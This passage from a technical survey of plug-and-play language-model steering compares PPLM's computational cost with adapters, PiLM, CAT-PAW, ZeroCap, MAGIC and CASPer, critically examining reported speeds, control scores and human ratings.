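Welbl and colleagues checked Perspective's toxicity scores against human judgments, with at least three annotators for each of 300 texts per method. Perspective ranked the methods in roughly the same order as the annotators did, but it was much less reliable on individual texts once a model had become less toxic. After the strongest interventions, annotators judged most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Many of these texts merely mentioned a minority. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30 percent of the texts scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". PPLM's drop from 0.44 to 0.25 on their model is therefore probably real, but some of the remaining 0.25 probably comes from false alarms.

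## The cost per token and modules trained to imitate the updates

PPLM's slowness limited several of the tests in the previous section. Ordinary generation takes one pass through the language model per token, while PPLM can take the equivalent of 40 or more.

### Counting the passes

For each new token, Uber's code runs the unmodified model once, makes m updates and ends with one steered forward pass. Each update consists of a forward and a backward pass. With a discriminator, both passes also go through the averaged next token, which doubles the computation per update.

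In training, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass because it computes gradients for the weights as well as the activations. PPLM doesn't need gradients for the weights, so its backward passes take about as much computation as its forward passes. Counting the two equally, a word list takes 2m + 2 passes per token and a discriminator takes 4m + 2.

| Passes per token | Word list, m = 3 | Discriminator, m = 10 |
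|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 1 | 1 |
| Forward passes in the updates | 3 | 20 |
| Backward passes, in forward equivalents | 3 | 20 |
| Final steered pass | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 42 |

This estimate is rough because it counts the unmodified model as one pass, although the code reruns that model on the whole text for every token. At the 50th token, that rerun takes more arithmetic than the other 41 passes together. It takes far less than 50 times as long as a normal pass, because a graphics processor (GPU) handles the tokens of a known text in parallel. Keeping a second, unmodified cache would avoid reprocessing the text.

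The updates for one token cannot run in parallel, since each starts from the result of the previous one. The code slows them further by copying the gradient from the GPU to main memory, adding it to the perturbation there and copying the result back. At the 50th token, each update copies about 10 megabytes each way. If the user asks for several texts, the code generates them one after another instead of as a batch.

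Reranking multiplies the computation again. For the best sentiment results, Dathathri and colleagues kept one passage out of ten, so each passage they kept took about 420 times as much computation as an ordinary one. In the ablation, reranking ten unsteered passages controlled sentiment about as well as the updates alone, but took about 10 passes per token instead of 42. For topics, the updates took only 8 passes per token and were far more effective than reranking.

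Backpropagation also needs extra memory. In ordinary generation, the program can discard a layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs them again, so the program has to keep them until the pass is over. These results take up little memory, because each pass processes only one token. The copies of the cache take up more. During an update, the GPU holds five arrays of about the same size: H, ΔH, their sum, the gradient and the unmodified model's cache. For the medium GPT-2 and a text of 50 tokens, the five arrays take up about 50 megabytes, compared with 1.4 gigabytes for the weights. For Llama-3-70B and a text of 128,000 tokens, they would take up 210 gigabytes.

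### Measured times

Three groups of researchers timed PPLM. *GeDi* (2020), which introduced a faster method, used the largest GPT-2, texts of 256 tokens and ten updates per token. In *Plug-in Language Model* (2024), Yang, Ma and Cheng used the medium GPT-2 to generate 50 tokens, which took 60.55 seconds with PPLM and 1.39 seconds without steering. In *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020), Madotto, Ishii and colleagues steered DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on Reddit conversations. They compared PPLM with an adapter, a small trained module, on an Nvidia 1080Ti.

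| Source | Language model | Faster method (seconds per token) | PPLM (seconds per token) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GeDi* | GPT-2 XL | 0.060 (unsteered) | 3.116 | 52 |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | 0.028 (unsteered) | 1.21 | 44 |
| Madotto and colleagues | DialoGPT medium | 0.123 (adapter) | 148.5 | 1,207 |

The ratios of 52 and 44 are close to the estimate of 42 for a discriminator with ten updates. PPLM took longer per token with GPT-2 XL because that model has more than four times as many parameters, and because rereading the text and copying the cache take longer as the text grows.

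A ratio of 1,207 is much harder to explain, because by the count above it would require about 300 updates per token. The 1080Ti is an older card, but it slows both PPLM and the adapter. Part of the gap may come from selection, since Madotto and colleagues sampled ten candidates for every reply. If their code generated PPLM's candidates one at a time and the adapter's in a batch, that would explain a factor of up to ten and leave a ratio of about 120.

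The 148.5 seconds per token reported for PPLM might also be the time for a whole reply, since ten candidates of twelve tokens each would take 145 seconds at 1.21 seconds per token. If every token had taken 148.5 seconds, writing 1,100 twelve-token replies for each of the study's six attributes would have taken about 136 days on one card. Madotto's thesis, *Taming the Beast*, repeats the figure as a time per token, so this explanation remains a guess. A slowdown of about 50 times is still the better estimate for a discriminator with ten updates.

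*GeDi* took 0.095 seconds per token, about 33 times faster than PPLM. It uses a second, smaller language model trained to generate text from control codes. For each possible next word, it compares the text's probability under the wanted code with its probability under the opposite code, and favours words that make the wanted code more likely. Scoring the whole vocabulary takes two passes through the small model and no gradients.

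Despite its extra computation, PPLM controlled sentiment less well than GeDi. Annotators rated continuations of 50 book openings for positivity on a scale from 1 to 5. Unsteered GPT-2 XL scored 3.18. PPLM scored 3.53 with positive steering and 2.62 with negative steering, compared with 3.65 and 1.98 for GeDi. PPLM's text resembled a book about as much as GeDi's did. However, GeDi needs a trained model of 345 million parameters, while PPLM's sentiment classifier has about 5,000.

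### Adapters trained on PPLM's replies

A chatbot has to answer within seconds, so Madotto and colleagues, including Dathathri, looked for a way to run the updates in advance. They used PPLM to generate a set of steered replies, then trained an adapter for each attribute to produce similar replies without any updates. They trained the adapters only on the text of these replies, not on the gradients or modified caches.

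An adapter is a small network that sits on top of each transformer layer and changes that layer's output. For a hidden state o of 1,024 numbers, it computes

adapter(o) = o + ReLU(LN(o) · W₁) · W₂

Layer normalisation (LN) brings the numbers to a standard scale. The matrix W₁ reduces them to a shorter list of b numbers, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₂ expands the list back to 1,024 numbers. The result is a correction to o. If W₂ contains only zeros, the correction is zero and the language model's behaviour is unchanged.

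Madotto and colleagues report that the adapters for one attribute are less than 1.5 percent of the size of the language model. With b = 100, for example, the 24 layers would need 24 × 2 × 1,024 × 100 = 4.9 million parameters, or 1.4 percent of the model's size. The arithmetic per token grows by a similar proportion.

Training adjusts only W₁ and W₂ in each layer, and minimises

−Σ log p(s(i) | dialogue, s(1), …, s(i−1))

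summed over all tokens s(i) of the replies that PPLM wrote. This is the usual training objective of a language model, applied to text from PPLM instead of text by people.

Madotto and colleagues cut 100 conversations into 1,100 short dialogue openings to use as prompts, with 80 percent for training and the rest for testing. The six attributes were positive, negative, question, business, sport, and science and technology. Three linear discriminators on DialoGPT's hidden states supplied the gradients. The sentiment discriminator was trained on 318,582 examples, which must include the labelled phrases in the Stanford treebank as well as its sentences. It was still a weak guide, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs to 100) of only 47 on new sentences, compared with 91 for the news-topic discriminator.

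Each method generated ten candidate replies to each test opening and kept the one that the discriminator scored highest. The table gives the percentage of these replies that separate classifiers classified as having the wanted attribute, their perplexity under GPT-2, and their share of distinct words.

| Method | Average | Positive | Negative | Business | Science and technology | Sport | Perplexity | Dist-1 |
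|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 32.91 | 65.67 | 19.40 | 17.41 | 91.04 | 27.86 | 39.60 | 0.22 |
| Weighted decoding | 34.54 | 58.21 | 28.86 | 19.40 | 91.04 | 36.82 | 53.03 | 0.25 |
| PPLM | 49.54 | 75.12 | 51.74 | 47.26 | 93.03 | 59.20 | 45.86 | 0.24 |
| Adapter | 70.01 | 93.03 | 73.13 | 68.66 | 99.00 | 83.08 | 41.57 | 0.17 |

The printed averages do not match the other columns. PPLM's five printed scores average 65.3, and even a sixth score of zero for questions would only lower that to 54.4, still above the printed average of 49.54. The adapter's five scores average 83.4, so it leads by about 18 points instead of 20. The percentages are all multiples of 1/201, so each score evidently comes from 201 replies, and chance could move a score near 50 percent by about 7 points. The adapter leads PPLM by more than that on every attribute except science and technology, where DialoGPT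 already scored 91 percent without steering.

Surprisingly, a module trained on PPLM's replies outdoes PPLM. One likely reason is that PPLM's errors vary from reply to reply while the attribute's vocabulary recurs, so training mostly picks up the vocabulary. Selection may also help. If the training replies were the best of ten candidates, the adapter learned to write like PPLM's best candidates, and the program then again chose the best of ten from the adapter's candidates.

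The replies became more alike as a result. The adapter's Dist-1 was 0.17, lower than that of unsteered DialoGPT. Madotto and colleagues read 200 of the adapter's replies and found that it relied on a few words, such as "horrible", "terrible" and "worst" for negative replies. In one conversation, a speaker described putting up an artificial Christmas tree and LED lights. PPLM's negative reply was that LEDs always seem to fail, while the adapter's was "That sounds like the absolute most boring thing. EVER." The adapter's reply is more negative, but it would suit almost any hobby. This is only one example, but it is consistent with the lower Dist-1.

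The same reading suggested two other reasons why some replies are hard to steer. Some dialogues allow only a few sensible answers, so the adapter's replies could sound abrupt when they introduced a new topic. The business topic was difficult because its typical words, such as "car" and "store", also occur in many other conversations.

Human judges compared pairs of replies to the same dialogue, and their choices confirmed the ranking. The adapter beat PPLM, which beat weighted decoding and unsteered DialoGPT. Replies by people came last, as expected, because nobody had asked those people to write in a particular style. All the differences were statistically significant except the one between weighted decoding and DialoGPT. The judges also found no significant difference in how human the replies from the four automatic methods sounded.

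PPLM's settings matter more with an adapter, because the adapter is trained on replies written with those settings and retains their effects. Madotto and colleagues varied the step size and the number of updates for positive and negative replies. They scored each combination by adding the log perplexity to the loss of the external classifier, so a low total meant the replies were both fluent and on target. DialoGPT already tends to be positive, probably because its developers filtered offensive replies out of its training data, so many combinations worked for positive replies and a few small updates were enough. Negative replies needed stronger steering, and fewer combinations produced them while keeping the text fluent. When both settings were high, neither positive nor negative replies were fluent.

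The adapter's training set contains about 880 replies, each generated by a run of PPLM, so the adapter saves time only for a user who needs more replies than that. A chatbot soon generates that many. *Every picture tells a story* (2022) used the adapters to control the style of stories based on images, and gave PPLM's heavy computation during generation as a reason.

### Updates from sampled continuations

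Once trained, the adapter works without the updates, but PPLM still has to generate the replies it is trained on. PPLM does this with a discriminator that takes the language model's hidden states as input and scores only one token ahead. PiLM, by Yang and colleagues, instead modifies the cache once every n tokens, and its score can come from any program that rates finished text.

Before each round of updates, the language model writes N trial continuations of n tokens each. The program rates each one, together with the text so far, and gives it a reward R. The aim is to change the cache so that the average reward rises. This average is

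R̄ = Σ p(τ)·R(τ)

where τ runs over all possible continuations. The cache affects the probabilities p(τ) but not the rewards. Since ∇p = p·∇log p, the gradient of the average is

∇R̄ = Σ p(τ)·R(τ)·∇log p(τ) ≈ (1/N) · Σ R(τᵢ)·∇log p(τᵢ)

where the second sum runs over the N trial continuations. The update then adds α∇R̄ to the cached keys and values. In an earlier account of the method, a master's thesis, Yang (2023), in *Plug-in Language Model*, also divided the gradient by its length, as PPLM does with γ = 1.

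Suppose that only two continuations are possible. A cheerful one has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 0.9, and a gloomy one has 0.8 and 0.1. Among 100 trials there will be about 20 cheerful ones and 80 gloomy ones. For the logit of the cheerful continuation, the derivative of log p is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 in a cheerful trial and −0.2 in a gloomy one. The estimate is

(20 × 0.9 × 0.8 − 80 × 0.1 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.128

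so the update makes the cheerful continuation more likely. The calculation uses the rewards only as numbers, which means that the scorer doesn't have to be differentiable.

This is REINFORCE, which Dathathri and colleagues had rejected for PPLM because they expected it to converge slowly. PiLM draws 100 continuations for each update to reduce the noise, but that may still be too few for a rare attribute. If one continuation in a hundred has the attribute, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the 100 has it, and the update then has nothing to reinforce unless the scorer gives partial credit.

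For sentiment, the reward was the probability that a ready-made Twitter classifier assigned to the target sentiment, minus 0.05 times the perplexity of the text under the language model. The second term keeps the text fluent. For topics, the program compared each word of the text with the words on the topic list, using word vectors that place related words close together, and added the two highest similarities. It stopped steering once the text contained two topic words. For detoxification, the reward was one minus the probability of toxicity.

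PiLM's sentiment settings are n = 10 and two updates per round, so a text of 50 tokens needs about 10 updates. PPLM makes 500 with a discriminator and m = 10. Each PiLM update takes far more computation, however, because it writes and scores 100 continuations and then backpropagates through ten tokens of each. Yang and colleagues measured 21.39 seconds for 50 tokens, about a third of PPLM's time. Yang had reported 44.76 seconds in the thesis and 13.92 in a test on topics, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Memory use also rises with n.

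Yang and colleagues varied n to test whether a longer look ahead helps.

| Tokens per continuation (n) | Perplexity | Right sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124.76 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 12.90 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 12.83 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 10.82 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 11.19 | 0.82 |

With n = 1, the text always had the right sentiment but was barely readable. Most of the improvement came from raising n to five tokens. Yang and colleagues attribute the better text to the extra information in longer continuations. The test can't confirm this, because n also determines how often the program steers. With two updates per round, a text of 50 tokens gets 100 updates when n = 1 and about four when n = 30. Weaker steering alone could explain both the lower perplexity and the lower success rate.

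In another test of PiLM, Yang and colleagues recomputed the cache from the text before each round, which removed all earlier perturbations. The number of listed topic words per text fell from 2.69 to 1.96. Unsteered GPT-2 averaged 0.44, so about a third of PiLM's gain came from perturbations that had stayed in the cache. Perplexity also fell, from 12.2 to 10.6, which suggests that the accumulated perturbations reduced fluency somewhat.

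### A network that predicts the updated cache

Sampling and backpropagation still make PiLM about 15 times slower than unsteered GPT-2. Yang and colleagues therefore saved the cache before and after the updates and trained a small network, the controller, to predict one from the other. It has two fully connected layers, and training minimises the squared error

(h̃ − controller(h))²

where h is a cache entry before the updates and h̃ is the same entry afterwards. In the version that Yang describes in the thesis, the controller takes the keys and values of one token at a time, so its size doesn't depend on the length of the text. Once trained, it replaces the entire process of writing, scoring and backpropagating. It took 2.2 seconds for 50 tokens, compared with 1.39 for unsteered GPT-2 and 60.55 for PPLM.

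The controller can produce more fluent text than the updates it imitates. Yang suggests that regression keeps the cache from straying too far from states in which the model writes well. A simple reason is that minimizing squared error averages the updates made to similar entries. If the updates move two nearly identical entries by +3 and −1, the best prediction for both is +1. Averaging cancels random differences between updates and keeps what they have in common.

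Yang and colleagues tested both versions of PiLM on GPT-2 medium and reran PPLM for comparison. For sentiment, they generated three texts from each of the 15 openings in the PPLM paper and scored them with a classifier trained on Yelp reviews. For topics, they counted how many different words from the topic list appeared in each text, and repeated the count with a second list that was not used for steering. For toxicity, they used the 100 prompts with the most toxic continuations in *RealToxicityPrompts* and averaged the scores from Perspective.

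| Method | Positive | Negative | Listed topic words | Held-out topic words | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| PPLM | 0.79 | 0.58 | 2.58 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| PiLM, sampled updates | 0.99 | 0.97 | 2.63 | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| PiLM, controller | 0.93 | 0.98 | 2.06 | 0.97 | 0.22 |

PiLM scores much better than PPLM on sentiment, but human annotators saw little difference. They preferred PiLM's sampled updates in 34 percent of cases and PPLM in 33 percent. PiLM's controller did somewhat better, preferred in 42 percent of cases against 32 percent for PPLM. On a five-point scale for fluency, PPLM scored 3.33, the sampled updates 3.43 and the controller 3.35. PiLM steers with one sentiment classifier and Yang and colleagues measured success with another, so both classifiers may give high scores to text that people would not rate as highly.

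PPLM may also have run with poor settings. One of its supposedly positive texts, about a lake, starts with plans for a new development and soon breaks down into fragments such as "and and the new". A grammar classifier scored PPLM's sentiment texts at 0.65 on average, compared with 0.75 for unsteered GPT-2's. Perplexity was again a poor indicator of these faults, at 14.5 for PPLM and 11.1 for GPT-2.

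Yang and colleagues also did not compare PiLM with an alternative that would take little extra compute. PiLM already writes and scores 100 continuations for each update, and the program could simply keep the best one and continue from there. Choosing among unsteered texts did well in the earlier experiments on negative sentiment and toxicity, so part of PiLM's success might be possible without changing the cache.

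On topics, PPLM used about as many listed words as PiLM but fewer held-out ones. PPLM still raised the number of held-out words from 0.37 to 0.69 per text, which is evidence against Yang and colleagues' conclusion that it suppresses words outside its list. The increase supports the argument that moving the cache also favours related words. PiLM has an advantage on held-out words because its reward gives credit for related words directly.

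The held-out word lists are a crude measure. In the lists that Yang prints, "galaxy" is on both the steering list and the held-out list for space, and "hypothesis" and "theory" are on both lists for science. The held-out words for religion include "SQL", "terrier" and "calculator".

For toxicity, the controller matched PPLM at a small fraction of the cost. Neither helped much, with a drop from 0.28 to 0.22.

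The controller's weakest result came with a larger model, LLaMA2-7B. Without steering, 43 percent of that model's texts counted as negative. The sampled updates raised this to 88 percent, but the controller raised it to only 53 percent. With 45 texts, that 10-point gain could be due to chance. The controller may have done worse here because LLaMA2-7B stores 262,144 numbers per token, more than five times as many as the medium GPT-2, so there is much more to predict. That can't be the whole explanation, because the controller for positive text reached 91 percent on the same model.

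Yang and colleagues also tried LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a version trained to follow instructions. When they simply asked it for positive or negative text, it succeeded in 97 and 95 percent of cases, respectively. They describe PiLM's results on the original model as "slightly inferior", which is hard to reconcile with 53 percent. PiLM is more useful for aims that are difficult to put into words but easy for a program to score.

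### What imitation gives up

PPLM can steer toward a new topic as soon as the user supplies a word list, but an adapter or a controller first needs a new training set, which the slow gradient method has to generate. Both modules also work with only one language model, because they are trained on its hidden states or its cache, so switching to another model means repeating the whole process.

Training a separate set of adapters for each attribute can also become a problem when there are many attributes. In *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue*, Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues (2020) wanted a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters to write in any of 217 styles, such as "curious" or "casual". Each style's adapters would be 1.4 percent of the model's size, so 217 sets would be about three times as large as the model. PPLM would need only one classifier with 217 classes. They got the best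 results by training the whole chatbot to respond to a style label, and this chatbot also wrote much faster than one steered with PPLM.

For Smith and colleagues, PPLM's main advantage was that the user can adjust its strength gradually while the model is in use, and can steer away from a style as well as towards it. A model trained with labels could learn different strengths if each label included a number for intensity, but they expected that this control would depend on the intensities in the training data and might not extend beyond them.

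The same limit applies to the imitating modules. One could multiply an adapter's correction by 0.5 or 2, but it was trained only at full strength. Neither the adapter nor the controller measures the attribute while the model writes. PPLM computes a new gradient for each text, whose direction depends on what the text already says. The controller makes the same change to a given cache entry whether or not the passage is already cheerful.

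The modules seem to carry over to new openings. Yang and colleagues trained a controller on the sentiment openings and tested it on the 20 essay openings from the topic test. It produced the right sentiment in 87 percent of the texts meant to be positive and 98 percent of those meant to be negative.

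## Later versions of the cache update

Adapters and controllers replace the gradient with a trained module. Other methods still compute gradients during generation, but change where the gradients are applied or what scores the text.

### A strength that varies with position

PPLM steers at every token, even where no word with the wanted attribute would fit. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding* that this is why strong steering produces incoherent and repetitive text. The word-list gradient supports their explanation, since it is no weaker at the logits when the listed words are improbable.

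Their method, CAT-PAW, multiplies the steering strength by a factor f that changes from token to token:

p(x|a) ∝ Π p(x(i) | x(<i)) · p(a | x(<i))^(λ·f(i))

Here x(<i) is the text before token i and λ is the overall strength, which for PPLM combines the step size and the number of updates. With a word list, the factor is

f(i) = t(i) / τ, with t(i) = Σ p(x(i) = w | x(<i)) over the listed words w

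The numerator is the total probability that the unmodified model gives to the listed words at this position. The threshold τ is set by hand, at 0.01 for the military list. Steering therefore runs at a fifth of its nominal strength when military words have a total probability of 0.002, and at 20 times that strength when they have 0.2. The factor adds almost no computation, because PPLM already computes the unmodified distribution for its KL penalty.

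CAT-PAW in effect removes the logarithm from PPLM's word-list score. If P is the probability of the listed words, the gradient of log P is ∇P/P. CAT-PAW multiplies this by P/τ, which leaves ∇P/τ if the steered and original models give the same P. The resulting update is small when P is low. This helps keep the sentence fluent, but it also makes steering weakest where the text is furthest from the topic.

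Gu and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt "The potato" and the military word list. With PPLM at λ = 0.03, which matches the published setting of three updates of 0.01, the text describes a popular European vegetable. At 0.06, the potato plant is the target of a "massive attack from the army". At 0.09, the potato is one of the world's first "war weapons", and the text soon collapses into "it was war war for war".

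The problem at λ = 0.09 starts after the words "one of the world's first". GPT-2's ten most probable next tokens there include "vegetables", "crops" and "fruits" but no military word, yet PPLM makes "war" the most probable. With CAT-PAW at the same λ, the sentence continues "major crops". When the text later mentions the British, GPT-2 assigns high probability to "army" and "navy" even without steering. The factor is now large, so "navy" becomes the most probable token, and the text describes the potato as a food source of the British navy.

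The example is flawed because "major" is itself on the military list, as a rank, which Gu and colleagues do not mention. It was not among GPT-2's ten most probable tokens after "first", and CAT-PAW made it the most probable. Steering therefore changed this word, and the sentence still made sense because "major" has a second meaning. They do report that ambiguous words such as "tank" and "company" make the military topic harder, since the factor cannot distinguish between their meanings.

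For sentiment, the list contains both positive and negative words, so steering is strongest wherever an opinion is likely. If GPT-2 is about to write "awful" after "The fruit tastes", CAT-PAW steers strongly towards "delicious". Gu and colleagues also trained a small attention layer to predict how relevant the next token would be to the attribute. It did no better overall than summing over the word list, probably because its training labels were rough estimates.

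### What the position factor gained

The main topic test used five openings that suit none of the topics, such as "The pizza" and "The lake", with 20 texts of 50 tokens for each opening and topic. Gu and colleagues tried a range of strengths for each method and chose the one with the best trade-off. The table shows the average number of listed words per text and the perplexity at that strength. Unsteered GPT-2 had a perplexity of 31.1 and averaged at most 0.29 listed words per text.

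| Topic | Listed words, PPLM | Listed words, with CAT-PAW | Perplexity, PPLM | Perplexity, with CAT-PAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 3.06 | 3.46 | 82.2 | 69.8 |
| Computers | 3.25 | 3.55 | 80.1 | 60.2 |
| Law | 3.35 | 4.31 | 60.3 | 54.1 |
| Politics | 3.40 | 4.19 | 76.0 | 56.5 |
| Science | 2.88 | 3.15 | 57.9 | 55.8 |
| Space | 2.41 | 2.90 | 67.0 | 58.7 |

CAT-PAW improved both measures on every topic, even on space, which GPT-2 almost never mentions unprompted. The word count somewhat overstates the improvement, because it counts the "major" in "major crops" as a military word. Human judges saw much less difference. On the military topic, their rating of topic strength rose from 41.0 to 43.4 percent and their fluency rating from 3.54 to 3.63 out of 5. With about 100 texts per method, changes this small could easily be due to chance.

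The gains nearly vanished for the topics of the military, science and space when the text began with the essay openings from the original PPLM test, which can lead to any topic. This fits the diagnosis, since varying the strength by position should matter most when the opening and the topic clash.

For positive sentiment, the openings were "My dog died" and "The food is awful". Perplexity rose by about 14 with PPLM and about 6 with CAT-PAW for every 10 percentage points of added positivity. Judges rated sentiment from −100 (the opposite of the target) to 100. The best PPLM setting scored 3.9 and CAT-PAW scored 10.3, so even CAT-PAW's texts were barely positive on average.

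The clearest gain was in detoxification. On two prompts known to elicit toxic text from GPT-2, the average toxicity score was 75 percent without steering, 44 percent with PPLM and 36 percent with CAT-PAW. Perplexity was 19.6, 31.8 and 20.8, respectively. Most tokens need no correction in this task, so leaving them unsteered reduces control only slightly.

CAT-PAW still works only for attributes that show in individual words. Gu and colleagues say it cannot handle clickbait, because no list of words captures that style.

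### Steering by an image

A word list or a small classifier can express only simple aims. *ZeroCap* (Tewel, Shalev and colleagues, 2021) used an image as the target, so that GPT-2 would write a caption for it. It scored the text with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. CLIP turns an image and a text into vectors, and the similarity of the vectors measures how well the image and text match.

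ZeroCap starts from a prompt such as "Image of a". At each position, it takes GPT-2's 512 most probable next tokens, appends each one to the text and has CLIP compare the result with the image. The similarities become a target distribution c over the candidates:

c(w) ∝ exp( similarity(image, text + w) / 0.01 )

Dividing by 0.01 magnifies small differences. If "eagle" gives a similarity of 0.30 and "man" 0.25, the difference of 0.05 becomes 5 in the exponent, and "eagle" gets 148 times the weight of "man".

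The program then changes the cached keys and values to reduce the loss

L = −Σ c(w)·log p̃(w) + 0.2·CE(p̃, p)

The first term is small when GPT-2's steered distribution p̃ gives high probability to the words that CLIP scores highly. The second term, a cross-entropy between the steered and original distributions, keeps the language fluent, as PPLM's KL penalty does. The second term's weight is 20 times that of PPLM's penalty, though the two are not strictly comparable because the attribute terms differ. Raising this weight made captions more fluent but less faithful to the image. ZeroCap makes five updates per token with a step size of 0.3 and normalises the gradient separately for each layer.

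The first term pushes the logit of word j by c(j) − p̃(j), which has the same form as the push from a word list, q(j) − p(j). ZeroCap therefore behaves like PPLM with a weighted word list that CLIP recomputes at every position. This avoids two difficulties with discriminators. CLIP takes ordinary text as input, so it does not depend on GPT-2's hidden states, and it scores real candidate words instead of a blend of embeddings, with no gradient passing through CLIP.

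Looking only one token ahead still caused problems. GPT-2 splits "zebra" into "zeb" and "ra", and CLIP could not match "zeb" alone well to an image, so early captions described zebras as striped animals. Tewel and colleagues therefore kept five partial captions in parallel (beam search) and chose the one that best matched the image. Captions also still repeated themselves, so they halved the probability of any token that had appeared in the last four steps.

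ZeroCap was tested on COCO, a standard collection of photographs with human-written captions. It scored 14.6 on CIDEr, which measures overlap with the human captions, while three systems trained on captioned images scored between 108 and 141. ZeroCap's captions differ in style from the human ones, which partly explains the gap. They used 8,681 different words, compared with at most 2,464 for the trained systems, and one described a tray of food as "a flight meal being served on the Boeing 707". They also matched the images better according to CLIP (0.87 against at most 0.78 for the trained systems), but ZeroCap optimises that score directly.

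Human ratings are better evidence. On 50 web images, people rated ZeroCap's captions 3.98 out of 5 for fit with the image and 3.79 for sounding human, compared with 3.21 and 3.17 for ClipCap, one of the trained systems. The images included subjects such as video games, which favor a model with broad knowledge of the web over one trained on COCO's everyday scenes.

Because the target is a vector, users can also add and subtract images. Subtracting the American flag from a picture of Barack Obama and adding the German flag produced "Angela Merkel". On 320 such analogies, the right answer appeared among the first five words about 30 percent of the time. Given the same arithmetic, ClipCap was right at most 5 percent of the time on four of the five kinds of analogy.

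### Dropping the gradient

ZeroCap uses CLIP to score every candidate word before it computes a gradient, so Tewel and colleagues also tried choosing words directly from those scores. Using CLIP's score alone gave the best match with the image but poor language, including "A real food model cake at Carpoolcar at Includes on San On". Adding GPT-2's score helped, but in a study with 50 images and 40 annotators, people still preferred ZeroCap's caption 70.5 percent of the time, against 20.6 percent for the combined score and 8.9 percent for CLIP alone.

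Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Can See*, reached the opposite result with a better-designed score. Their method, MAGIC, picks the word v with the highest value of

(1 − α)·p(v) − α·max s(v, x(j)) + β·f(v)

among GPT-2's k most probable candidates. The first term is GPT-2's probability. The second penalises a word whose hidden state resembles that of any earlier token x(j), which discourages repetition. The third is CLIP's preference for the word, rescaled to sum to one over the candidates. For COCO, Su and colleagues used k = 45, α = 0.1 and β = 2. In the terms used for PPLM's rivals, this is weighted decoding.

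MAGIC was 26.6 times as fast as ZeroCap. Ordinary sampling, which doesn't use the image, was about 70 times as fast as ZeroCap, so MAGIC took less than three times as long as ordinary sampling. MAGIC's captions were also closer to the human ones than ZeroCap's were. BLEU-4, in the last column, measures shared four-word sequences.

| System on COCO | Language model | CIDEr | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
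| ZeroCap, original test | GPT-2 as released | 14.6 | 2.6 |
| ZeroCap, rerun by Su and colleagues | GPT-2 trained further on captions | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| MAGIC | GPT-2 trained further on captions | 49.3 | 12.9 |

Su and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on the text of COCO's captions, without the images, although they call MAGIC "training-free". The training took under two hours on one graphics card. ZeroCap's CIDEr score more than doubled when they gave it the same model for a fair comparison. More than half of the 35-point gap between the original ZeroCap and MAGIC therefore seems to come from learning the style of COCO captions. When Su and colleagues trained GPT-2 on captions from Flickr30k, another collection, MAGIC's score on COCO fell to 18.3. They left ZeroCap out of that test because it was too slow.

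*Zero-Shot Video Captioning with Evolving Pseudo-Tokens* (Tewel, Shalev and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by ZeroCap's developers, compared the two methods on video. MAGIC again came closer to the human captions on the MSR-VTT dataset, with a CIDEr of 7.4 against 5.8 on the scale used above. But ZeroCap's captions matched the videos better (0.575 against 0.434) when scored with BLIP, an image–text model that neither method uses for steering. For a video about paying by phone, MAGIC described a double-decker bus and a person texting. MAGIC's further training seems to have made its sentences sound like captions without making them reliably accurate.

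The same paper has a new version of the cache update that lets a sentence's opening words benefit from updates made later in the sentence, which ZeroCap's version does not. In front of the prompt, it puts a few tokens that have keys and values in the cache but correspond to no words. The program adjusts these keys and values by one gradient step for each token it writes. After a full sentence, it keeps the adjustments and writes the sentence again from the start. After 16 sentences, it chooses the one that CLIP rates highest.

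The new version outperformed MAGIC and ZeroCap on MSR-VTT, with a CIDEr of 11.3 and a BLIP score of 0.675. It also had the lowest perplexity, at 18, compared with 30 for MAGIC and 55 for ZeroCap. Some of the gain may come from choosing the best of 16 sentences. Each sentence takes about five seconds on a Titan X graphics card, so a caption takes about a minute and a half.

### Rewriting a given sentence

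PPLM can continue a text but cannot revise one. *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (Madaan, Bedathur and Saha, 2022) introduces CASPer, which adapts PPLM to revise existing texts for testing classifiers. A developer might change a film review from negative to positive to see whether a sentiment classifier's output changes, or insert a place name to check that the output stays the same.

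CASPer replaces GPT-2 with BART, a model that takes in a whole text and, without steering, outputs a near copy of it. BART's encoder turns the source text into vectors, and its decoder uses these vectors to generate every word, so the output tends to stay close to the source even after steering has changed some words.

A KL term provides the second anchor. An earlier workshop paper, Madaan, Saha and Bedathur (2021), *Robust Text Perturbation using Sequence-to-Sequence Pre-Training*, gives the loss for a rewritten text y as

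L = −log p(a|y) + Σ KL(p̃(t) ‖ p(t))

where p(t) is BART's unsteered distribution for word t and p̃(t) the steered one. (The 2022 paper prints a minus sign before the sum, which would reward departures from the source. This must be a slip, since the text describes the opposite.) The KL term has a weight of 1, a hundred times PPLM's. At that weight, the ideal distribution is exactly the one that Bayes' rule prescribes, p(a|y)·p(y|source), although CASPer's perturbations may not be able to reach it.

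CASPer adds a separate vector to the decoder's last hidden state at each position, just before the model computes the word probabilities. Madaan and colleagues describe this as perturbing BART in the same way as PPLM, but CASPer leaves the cache unchanged. It therefore lacks the lasting effect on later words that PPLM gets from the cache, but it optimises the vectors for all positions together, over about 100 gradient steps, and the attribute model is applied to the complete text. In the workshop version, the gradient came from REINFORCE, as in PiLM.

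The main test was to turn negative Yelp and IMDb reviews into positive ones. The table compares CASPer with PPLM and two rewriting methods. One is a masked model, which replaces single words by filling in blanks. The other is Polyjuice, a GPT-2 trained on pairs of original and altered sentences. Similarity measures how close the output is to the source in meaning, and BLEU-4 measures how much wording they share.

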